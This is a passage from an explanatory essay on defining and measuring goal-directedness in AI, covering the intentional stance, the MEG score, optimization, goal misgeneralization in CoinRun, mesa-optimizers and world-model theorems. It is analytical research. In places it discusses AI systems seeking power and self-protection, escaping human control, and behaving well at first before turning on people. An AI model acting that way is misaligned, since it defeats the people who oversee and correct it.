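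Both proposals bring utility or reward functions back under a simplicity constraint, but they can disagree about the same system. *Agents and Devices* compares a goal with the system's mechanism, so it classes a triangle that goes straight to a balloon as an agent. Kosoy's definition compares the goal with every policy that achieves it as well as the system does. Since a short program can reach a balloon on a small grid, the triangle has very little goal-directed intelligence under this definition. Her definition measures something closer to skill at a hard task. It also lacks a procedure for scoring a real system, because no general method can compute K and nobody can check every policy. Kosoy listed the difficulty of evaluating g among the open problems.

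### What the observer contributes

Ngo objected that the intentional stance works only if we already know which goals a system is likely to have. Dennett had acknowledged that such predictions depend on assumptions about the system's goals and information. For animals, we can infer a list of likely goals from natural selection, beginning with food and safety. For a chess computer, the list comes from the rules of the game. *Agents and Devices* specified four balloons as the possible goals. Nobody has such a list for a neural network with a trillion parameters, and Ngo pointed out that a theory of agency should itself tell us whether intuitions about human goals extend to such a network.

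People also see goals where a mechanical explanation would do better. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, looked for keywords in what a user typed and turned the user's words into questions. Some users became attached to it very quickly. This is a good reason not to rely on people's impressions, but it does not count against the criterion itself. A fair comparison would favor the mechanical explanation, because a short list of keyword rules predicts ELIZA's replies almost word for word, much better than any goal does.

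The worry that the verdict depends on who is observing is harder to dismiss. In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. This suggests that a chess computer could have goals for its opponent but none for a cleverer engineer. Dennett later resisted this conclusion by imagining Martians who can predict every particle on Wall Street. They foresee each movement of a stockbroker's finger as he dials to order 500 shares of General Motors. But they miss a real pattern if they don't see that countless other movements, or another broker, could have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. Dennett concluded that observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact.

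In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers a more precise test of whether a goal explains behavior. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells. Bennett doubts that physiology would show what these behaviors have in common that other behaviors lack. They share the goal of finding food, so citing that goal helps explain them even to someone who knows the whole mechanism. By this standard a thermostat has no goal, because a single switch accounts for everything it does.

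The result still depends partly on the observer. Fernandez accepted that the effort of a prediction depends on who makes it, and that the length of a description depends on the programming language. He was reassured by a theorem that changing the language changes the comparison by at most a constant, but that constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages, which could easily be more than the 200 bits at stake on the small grid. The observer's list of hypotheses is a more practical example. For the same path of the triangle that turned from the magenta balloon to the green one, the calculation strongly favored the device explanation when its agents could not change goals, and favored the agent explanation by odds of more than 10¹⁴ to 1 when they could.

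The argument about power has a more important gap than these. Fernandez expected most systems that fit his definition to seek computing power and protect themselves, because an observer who knew the utility function would predict this. In a 2021 comment under *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Shah asked why the prediction should come true. A system may have acted as if it had a goal in every situation so far, but none of those situations involved human extinction, so its record does not show that treating it as having a goal would still predict its behavior in one that did. He thought the argument needs something more, such as facts about the system's internals or about what training tends to produce. A respondent said that one can also require the goal model to hold in new situations. This requirement is sensible, but the respondent conceded that meeting it takes further assumptions about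 how the system works.

A reader of Fernandez's post raised a related difficulty with judging a design before building it. To find out whether a utility function describes the proposed system well, one would have to work out how the system would behave, and anyone who can do that can check directly whether it would deceive people.

### Scoring a mouse

In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues proposed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which gives a system a score instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. The score measures how much better one can predict the system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random.

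To cover weak agents as well as strong ones, they consider every level of success that a policy could reach. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible, which avoids adding assumptions. For a single decision, such a policy chooses action a in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(β · E[U | a, s]). When β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes ever more likely. MEG uses whichever β predicts the real system best:

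MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln p_β(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, n is the number of actions available at each decision, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

Suppose a mouse stands in a corridor with cheese at one end, and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. With the best β, the predicted chance is also 80%, so the average log probability of the mouse's choice is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it, because β can be negative. The score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with cheese, good or bad, is an accident.

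MEG rules out Shah's construction without penalizing complexity. The observer chooses which variables the utility function can depend on and excludes the system's own actions. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, no utility function can reward one exact sequence of steps. A system that can't affect the chosen variables always scores zero.

If the system's goal is unknown, an algorithm can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested both this search and the score for a known reward on a grid of 4 by 10 cells, where a simulated walker has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. As they made the walker's moves more random, both scores fell toward zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true reward fell because doing well became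 weaker evidence that the walker was pursuing it. The score from the search stayed high because the best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the search found that the narrower goal of reaching only those squares fit the walker's behavior.

Computing a system's MEG score requires running different policies in its environment, which may be impractical for large systems. The result can also depend on which variables are chosen. With a broad enough class of utility functions, any system that always gives the same output for the same input is maximally goal-directed toward its own outputs, so it would be pointless to score a language model on the text it writes. A system may score low only because the chosen variables leave out its actual goal. "Measuring Goal-Directedness" therefore presents MEG as a measure of the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides.

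### Which cheese?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They first consider a mouse searching for cheese when there is none. Since every route is equally good, one cannot tell a mouse that wanders at random from one that searches perfectly. They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

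Neither case is a strong objection to MEG. When no move affects the outcome, every policy scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this for the missing cheese but object that zero is then also the highest possible score, which makes all behavior equally goal-directed toward the cheese. This result is correct for a measure of evidence, because nothing the mouse does in such a grid could reveal whether it wants cheese.

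Their example of two mice is harder to answer. MEG treats everything outside the system as a fixed environment, but when two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The same problem arises for AI systems that deal with people and with one another.

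The most serious problem is deciding how specifically to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to choose between such descriptions, and conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They would keep the scores, but ask researchers to state the assumptions behind them and to study how goal-directed behavior arises in multi-agent simulations.

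Dennett allowed that two interpretations of the same person might be about equally good, and held that this too would be an objective fact. The same reply can be made here, since everyone who does the calculation with the same goals, variables and environment gets the same number. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the mouse's behavior does not determine how to choose them. In a grid with a single piece of cheddar, the goals "this piece", "cheddar" and "any cheese" predict the same moves and get the same score. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to move the cheddar, or swap it for brie, and see where the mouse goes.

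## Testing behavior when circumstances change or ability is limited

A flexible system changes its plan when circumstances change, so that its actions still serve the same goal. To test for flexibility, an experimenter picks a candidate goal, makes a change after which the old behavior no longer serves that goal, and watches whether the behavior changes to match. For example, if a mouse has learned to turn left for cheese, the experimenter can move the cheese and see whether the mouse changes its route. Repainting the walls would not test flexibility, because turning left would still work.

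### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists use this kind of test to tell goal-directed actions from habits. In their review *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) give two criteria for a goal-directed action. The action must reflect knowledge of its outcome, and the animal must want that outcome at the time. A habit is an action that past rewards have ingrained and that no longer depends on whether the animal wants the outcome.

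In the standard experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter makes the food unpalatable, then gives the rat the lever again but delivers no food. If the rat was pressing to get the food, it should now press less than a rat whose food is still good, rather than carry on from habit. The experimenter withholds the food because a habit might also fade if every press brought something nasty, and a rat that was only learning a new habit would then look goal-directed. In a related test, the experimenter makes the food equally available whether or not the rat presses, and a goal-directed rat then presses less.

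Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, offers an explanation of the difference. A model-free learner stores how well each action has turned out. A rat that learned this way would store something like "pressing is good", and could correct that only by pressing more. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and evaluates the result when it chooses. A rat that learned this way would know that pressing brings pellets, so it would have no reason to press once it finds pellets disgusting.

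The same action can pass the test early in training and fail it later. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues in which people learned to act for food rewards. When the food lost its value, people with little training responded to the loss, while people with extensive training did not. "Goal-directed" therefore describes a particular action at a particular stage of training, and a definition that classifies whole systems would not capture this.

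Habits in people may be harder to produce than this suggests. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce them in experiments. People can also fail the test because the experimenter did not make the reward worthless to them. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that people who still want the outcome will keep acting to get it, and that researchers may then mistake a goal-directed action for a habit. This would be a serious difficulty with AI systems, because there is no obvious equivalent, for a trained neural network, of feeding a person popcorn until they refuse any more. It is easier to leave the reward alone and change what the system has to do to get it.

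### Robustness without wanting

Alex Flint's definition of optimization, in *The ground of optimization* (2020), also depends on how a system responds to disturbance, but it doesn't refer to wants or knowledge. An optimizing system tends to move toward a small set of target states from any starting point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and it keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. Flint's system includes everything involved in the process, so when a house is being built, the builders are part of the system along with the bricks.

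One of his examples of an optimizing system is a program that finds the square root of 2 by making a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still reaches the same answer. Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

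Flint applied the definition to a ball in a valley and to a growing tree. A thermostat and a fire meet it in the same way:

| System | Where it tends to end up | A disturbance it overcomes | A disturbance that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | At the bottom | A push up the side | A barrier partway down |
| Thermostat, heater and room | Near the set temperature | An open window | A cut wire |
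| Growing tree | At full size | The loss of a branch, or even of the trunk | A lasting drought |
| Fire in a pile of dry logs | Ash | Someone moving the logs around | A thorough soaking |

Few people would accept that a fire has the goal of producing ash, and Flint never claimed that every optimizing system is goal-directed. He described goal-directed agents as a smaller group within the optimizing systems and put the tree outside that group, but his definition does not specify how to identify them. A reviewer of his post complained that his definition of optimizing systems also covers bacteria spreading an infection and runaway global warming, which are dangerous for different reasons from AI and need different remedies.

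One possibility is to require more robustness. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over a barrier that would stop the ball if only gravity were moving it. Flint treats this as a difference of degree, with the ball at one end of the scale and the robot near the other. But a tree that grows back from a stump can recover from worse damage than any robot could in 2020, so a strict enough robustness requirement might count the tree as goal-directed and exclude the robot.

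Flint also discusses retargetability, which is whether a tiny change to the system would make it pursue a different target just as robustly. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the ball somewhere else, but no tiny change can retarget the ball without the robot. The tree is an intermediate case, since one would have to edit the genes in all its cells. Requiring retargetability would exclude the ball and the fire, but it would not exclude a thermostat, which one can easily retarget by turning the dial.

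The reviewer suggested that an agent must also be able to learn, meaning that it can bring about its target in a range of environments without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Suppose someone secretly replaces the heater with an air conditioner. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the machine on, the room gets colder, and the machine stays on. A system that could learn would discover that the switch now cools the room and would leave it off. The learning requirement is close to the psychologists' requirement that an action reflect knowledge of its consequences, and it excludes all four systems in the table. The example also shows that the kind of disturbance matters more than the number of disturbances a system survives.

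### The coin at the end of the level

Koch, Langosco and colleagues applied this kind of change to trained neural networks in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), later revised as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right, the only source of reward. They trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, and it learned to reach the coin reliably.

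The researchers then tested the agent on new levels with the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, sometimes picking the coin up by accident on the way. In training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" had required the same moves, so a perfect record on any number of those levels could not have shown which goal the agent was pursuing.

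A further change showed that "get to the end" did not quite describe the agent's goal either. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. If the actor had the same aim, it should have stopped at the wall. But when the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Its behavior fits "move right" better than any goal involving the wall or the coin.

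This makes CoinRun a less clear example of a wrong goal. "Move right" describes the agent's own actions, as does "pick actions that start with the letter A", which Shah was sure should not count as a goal. The agent arguably has a habit of running right and some skill at staying alive, rather than a goal. Another experiment by Koch and colleagues is more convincing. They trained an agent in mazes where it needed keys to open chests, and rewarded it only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. No fixed direction of movement leads to all the keys, so collecting keys looks much more like a goal.

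An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can be just as goal-directed as one with the intended goal. Koch and colleagues generated paths on a grid and used the method from *Agents and Devices* to estimate the probability that each came from an agent. The probability was 0.9999 both for a path to the goal's old location and for a path to its new one, but only 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route. They distinguish failures of capability, in which a system no longer acts competently in new circumstances, from failures in which it competently pursues something else. They consider the second kind more dangerous because an incompetent system can do harm only by accident.

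Putting the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels made the agent ignore it much less often. Shah and others repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level would go for coins placed anywhere. In both experiments, the researchers already knew which two goals they needed to separate, so they knew which feature of the levels to vary.

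### Trying and succeeding

The CoinRun agent was able to reach the coin but did not try to. Systems also commonly pursue goals they are unable to reach. Under Flint's definition, a weak chess player and the board would not count as a system that moves toward victory, however much the player wants to win. If a system fails to reach a goal, an observer needs to know whether it lacked the ability or was not pursuing the goal.

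Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

GD = (E[R | π] − E[R | π₀]) / (max E[R | π′] − E[R | π₀])

Here R is the total reward on a task, π is the model's policy, and π₀ is a policy that chooses actions at random. The maximum is over every policy π′ with the same relevant capabilities as the model. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

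The tasks involve stacking blocks in a simulated world. In the simplest, a model has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm for one measurement and 0.2 cm for the average of 16. The experimenters also test how well the model can measure by asking it only to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulate the towers it would build if it measured that well during the larger task.

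For example, two blocks picked at random from five make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough that it could average 17 cm, but its towers average only 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. Another model also averages 16 cm but scores 1, because its measurements are too poor for it to do better.

The other three tasks involve two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the model knows the block heights and only has to work out the best arrangement. In another, it must also build the towers, while random errors spoil some of its actions and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupt it. The last task also requires it to measure the blocks.

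Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, then continued without repeating the measurements, even though its output included a remark that it should probably measure them several times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

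The scores depended on more than ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the arrangement, which lowered their scores. No model did that task perfectly, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they used most of the ability they had. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a separate test of how often they would rebuild a tower that kept falling. This is some evidence that the score reflects a stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

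The measure assumes that a model does its best on the small tasks. If it doesn't, the experimenters will underestimate its abilities and score it too high. The experimenters argue that small tasks plausibly demand less persistence, and they checked that longer text in the larger tasks did not explain the drop in performance. They also left out reasoning models, which often made up the simulated world's responses, so the results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

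The score also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A developer may have trained a model to give short answers or finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that aim instead. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to people weighing a task against saving energy. A low score is therefore no evidence that a system lacks goals. The agent that collected useless keys would score badly if R counted opened chests, because it was using its abilities to collect keys instead. For the argument that AI would seek power, such a system matters at least as much as one that diligently does what people ask.

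Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that allowing for capability could help with a case like a stone that craves cheese. A stone can't move, so no one can tell a stone that wants cheese from one that doesn't. The stone's actual, random and best possible results are identical, so GD is 0 divided by 0, and the formula avoids giving the stone a high score only by giving it no score.

Goal pursuit without much competence also appears in more realistic settings. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer, measuring how often they intended to pursue a task regardless of whether it was feasible or safe and, separately, how often they carried out the undesirable behavior. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, showed the intention in 84.4% of cases but followed through in only 21.1%. For LLaMA-3.2-11B, the figures were 88.8% and 17.7%. Someone judging these agents only by what they accomplished would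 have thought them much more cautious than they were.

### Changes nobody tried

A system that passes one set of tests may fail another. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids with walls to a goal square. They rotated and reflected the grids, swapped the start with the goal, and exchanged rows with columns. None of these changes made a significant difference to the model's performance, which suggests that it was pursuing the goal square and not relying on quirks of the layout.

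The next test added a key to the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. In grids with two equally short routes, the model took the one with a useless key about two-thirds of the time. The four earlier changes to the layout had not revealed this tendency to move toward the key.

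The model also made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Arghal and colleagues note that such failures may reflect limited ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness, and give this as one reason to examine a model's internals too. In theory, behavior alone can be enough to identify a goal if the agent sees everything, maximizes utility perfectly and generalizes perfectly, and the experimenter can put it in any environment. The researchers doubt that language models meet these conditions.

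No experimenter can try every environment. The most informative test of the argument about power would give a capable system a real opportunity to escape human control, which nobody could do safely. Testers have to simulate the opportunity instead, and a system that recognizes the simulation may behave differently when the opportunity is real.

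## Looking inside for a world model and a search over plans

If testers could tell from a system's internals what it would try to do before running it, they would not have to simulate a chance to escape. Daniel Filan, in *bottle caps aren't optimisers*, describes a case where this would help. Someone trains a neural network to earn a reward, but the network ends up choosing its actions by how well they score on some other metric. Nothing looks wrong because the metric has so far correlated with the reward, but the network might later pursue something nobody wanted.

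Filan, an alignment researcher, hoped for a definition of optimization that people could check against a program's source code, partly so they could avoid running programs that meet it. He thought Dennett's criterion was unsuitable because anyone with the source code can compute the program's behavior mechanically, without using a goal to predict it.

### Why a bottle cap is not an optimizer

Under one common definition, a system optimizes whatever there is much more of than there would be if the system did not exist or behaved at random. Filan's counterexample, which came largely from the alignment researcher Abram Demski, is a bottle cap. Without the cap the water would spill or evaporate, so the cap meets the definition, but it is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in.

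Filan admitted that a defender could exclude the cap because "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than any goal. His other example, his liver, is much harder to describe. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and it could do hardly anything else that would leave him with more money. Still, it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance. He later argued, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, that the definition also leaves out some real optimizers. A simple case would be a chess program with an equally strong backup. Removing the program would not lose any games, because the backup would take over, but the program still works out how to win.

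*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal process rather than its results. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function that it explicitly represents. A planning program qualifies because it searches for plans that do well by its objective. The paper supports this definition with the example of the bottle cap, which is not an optimizer, although the person who designed it is. In a 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and contrasted it with Dennett's and Flint's.

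Hubinger and colleagues thought behavior was a poor guide because, as in Shah's construction, some objective fits any behavior at all, even a bottle cap's. They also expected the internal objective to matter most in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a training process rewards a network for reaching doors, in mazes where every door happens to be red. The process might produce what they call a mesa-optimizer, a network that runs a search of its own with an objective of its own. That objective could be to reach doors or to reach red things, and both would earn full marks in training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the network would go to whichever it was searching for, and someone who had found the objective inside it would know which in advance. (The CoinRun agent that Koch and colleagues trained later failed in a similar way, but "move right" takes no search. A network can competently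 do the wrong thing without being an optimizer.)

The definition also makes it possible to ask when training would produce an optimizer, which is the kind of question Ngo wanted to answer about systems that nobody has built. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, with each bit halving the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend and has to prepare the network for N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend f(x) bits on enabling the network to do x bits of searching for itself, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

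(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits of optimization. For example, let P be 1,000 and let each bit of search ability cost 10 bits of training, so that f(x) = 10x. With two situations the total is 500 − 4x, so it is best to build no search at all. With 100 situations it is 10 + 0.9x, so it is best to build as much as possible. Search therefore pays off when a system has to cope with great variety. They guessed that a network would need nothing of the kind for tic-tac-toe, which simple rules can solve, but that one trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

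Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but conceded in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. They also wrote that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition, and that this and the difficulty of interpreting networks would make it hard to decide whether a given network was one. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had yet developed the definition he had asked for.

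### What counts as an objective, and what counts as search

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo called the definition a promising start but asked what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents. The requirement for an explicitly represented objective is easiest to check in the systems where it matters least, such as a thermostat, which shows its target on a dial. Nobody can point to the part of a person's brain that holds what the person wants. The definition could allow an objective spread across millions of a network's weights in no obvious order, but it would then have to specify which patterns of weights count. Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning avoids the problem by not requiring an explicit objective.

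Ngo also complained that the definition does not distinguish a human planner from gradient descent, which trains most neural networks by repeatedly making small changes to their weights that reduce the error. Gradient descent and Flint's program for finding the square root of 2 both search, and both have an explicit objective. But neither predicts how its steps will affect the world outside the calculation, so neither could discover that power would be useful. This is a serious problem for using the definition in the risk argument, and Ngo's own list of six traits was partly an attempt to fix it.

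Demski also thought the definition was too narrow. *Selection vs Control*, his 2019 response to Hubinger and colleagues, divided optimization into two kinds. A selection process can try many options, evaluate each one, and output the best. Gradient descent and natural selection are examples. A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows a single path, and each turn affects which turns it can make later.

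The definition covers selection and excludes control, unless the controller has a search inside it. A chess program is a controller of this kind, because it gets only one chance at each game but considers many moves before making one. A guided missile may work without a search. It can track its target with a simple model of the world and compute its course from a formula, without comparing alternatives. Such a missile has a world model and a represented target but is not an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Demski thought that things become agent-like somewhere before the stage of the chess program, but he did not say where. He also remained unsure whether selection and control were two types of object or two ways of analyzing the same object.

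The distinction matters for safety. Demski thought that a powerful controller without search could be badly misaligned, but that it would not devise a plan to behave well at first and turn on people once it was strong enough. In 2020 he applied the distinction to what networks learn. A learned controller might be like a very elaborate thermostat, with rules of thumb that tend to bring about some result, which sounds less worrying than a learned search. He was not fully reassured, because some networks keep improving at a task after training ends and their weights stop changing. Nobody had shown that these networks search, but they can adapt to new situations and behave in novel ways. One reader found this unremarkable, arguing that a network playing unfamiliar slot machines has to respond to which ones have paid out, just as a network playing Pong has to respond to where the ball is.

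In 2020, a commenter replying to Demski asked "to what extent are mesa-controllers with simple behavioural objectives going to be simple?" The commenter considered AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two networks that played complex video games well although their designers had not built in any search. The commenter doubted that the networks had learned to search internally, but did not find it implausible.

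### Splitting a system into a goal and an optimizer

Mark Xu tried to state the mechanistic criterion more carefully in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021), with Hubinger as his mentor. He began with an analogy to finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. A deterministic automaton is in one state at a time, while a nondeterministic one can follow several branches at once. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts the same strings, but the equivalent may need exponentially more states. For example, to accept strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth digit from the end is a 1, a nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states and a deterministic one needs 1,024.

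A machine's behavior therefore can't show whether it is mechanistically deterministic or nondeterministic. If a machine accepts those strings, the nondeterministic description is much shorter than the deterministic one, so Xu would call the machine behaviorally nondeterministic. Someone who opened it might still find 1,024 states and no branching, which would make it mechanistically deterministic.

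Xu treated goals in the same way. A system is behaviorally goal-directed if attributing a goal to it helps to predict what it does, and mechanistically goal-directed if doing so helps to predict its internal structure, because the system can be separated into a goal and a process that optimizes for it. He adapted four of the five tests from the review by Shimi, Campolo and Collman. For instance, the part that holds the goal should be fairly compact, and the optimizing part should be able to achieve the goal in a broad range of environments.

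Xu left far-sightedness out of his criterion. He considered far-sighted systems more dangerous than near-sighted ones but no more goal-directed, since the internal difference could be as small as one number that sets the weight given to later rewards. This makes sense for a definition based on internal mechanism, but it means that a system could fully meet the criterion without ever looking far enough ahead for power to be useful.

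Xu conjectured that behaviorally goal-directed systems will also be mechanistically goal-directed, at least when their goals are complicated enough and their environments diverse enough. The conjecture would be false if a large collection of rules of thumb could reliably achieve complicated goals in varied environments. The main obstacle is that nobody knows how much optimization such a collection can store, a question Xu left open. He also gave no procedure for dividing a real network into its goal and its optimizer.

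### Three ways through a maze

Xu mentions that a maze-solver could use either good heuristics or a systematic search. Suppose a program receives a map that shows the walls, the exit and its own position, and returns one move. In every training maze, a corridor leads to a junction, where one route to the exit starts on the left and another on the right. The routes vary in length and shape and never branch, but the left one is always shorter. Three programs could solve these mazes.

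- A lookup table stores a move for every cell of every training maze.
- A reflex policy follows the corridor and turns left at the junction. A network could learn this from rewards.
- A tree search extends both routes on the map until they reach the exit, counts the steps, and starts along the shorter one.

All three make the same moves in every training maze, so any score that depends only on those moves, including the one MacDermott and colleagues proposed, must be the same for all three.

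Testing the three programs on new mazes can show how they differ. The lookup table has no entry for an unfamiliar maze, while the other two programs still take the shortest route. If someone builds a wall far along the left route, the reflex policy still turns left and walks into a dead end. The tree search turns right at the junction.

These tests could not distinguish a large enough table from a search. A grid of 5 by 5 cells has 40 places where a wall could stand between neighboring cells, which allows 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, layouts. A table that covered all of them, with every position of the exit, would behave exactly like the search in any maze of that size. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a system that learns the output for every input separately is never an optimizer. But in a task where the search's behavior was dangerous, a table that produced the same behavior would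 be just as dangerous. Looking for a search inside a system is still useful because finding one is evidence of how the system would behave in situations that nobody has tried, and because no table could be large enough to cover the real world.

Looking inside separates the programs without any new mazes:

| Program | What an inspector finds | What one change inside does |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | A separate stored move for each cell of each maze | Editing an entry alters one move in one maze |
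| Reflex policy | A rule that uses only the nearby walls | Reversing the rule sends the program right at every junction, wherever the exit is |
| Tree search | A map, the exit's position, and unfinished routes with their lengths | Moving the exit in the program's copy of the map alters the whole route to suit |

The changes in the last column are better evidence than the contents alone, because a program might contain an accurate map that has no effect on its moves, like the predictor inside Shah's twitching robot. If moving the exit on the internal map makes the program go to the new place, the program must be using the map.

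Guessing a network's learned program from its training mazes is also risky. A list of every turn in one long maze is longer than a general method for solving mazes. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training with a strong preference for short programs could therefore produce a general search even if the network was trained on only one maze.

### What competence implies about a world model

One thing an inspector would look for is a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves mathematically that any agent competent enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment, however it was built or trained.

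The agent in the theorem receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

In the proof, an experimenter recovers the agent's model by offering it choices. Suppose the agent has learned the probability that a door opens, and the experimenter wants to know it. The experimenter lets the agent choose between two goals: that the door opens more than k times in ten tries, or that it opens k times or fewer. If the true probability is 0.7, the best choice is "more than k" for every k up to 6, and "k or fewer" from 7 onward. The value of k at which a good agent switches shows that the probability is close to 0.7, and more tries give a more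 precise estimate.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate that one can extract from the agent. For n greater than 1, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.24 when n is 11, 0.07 when n is 101, and 0.02 when n is 1,001. An agent that often fails but can handle very long sequences must still have learned an accurate model. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no model. Richens and colleagues show that it can choose perfectly while its choices give no information about the probabilities. This supports the intuition that looking ahead is related to modeling the world.

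They also tried the method on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition on failure rates. The extracted model's average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent sees all of it, and that its probabilities never change. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, since otherwise it could not return to the door for another try. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and to less general agents. The assumption that every state is reachable from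 every other is a particular problem for the risk argument, which is largely about things that nobody can undo, such as people switching off an AI or losing control of it.

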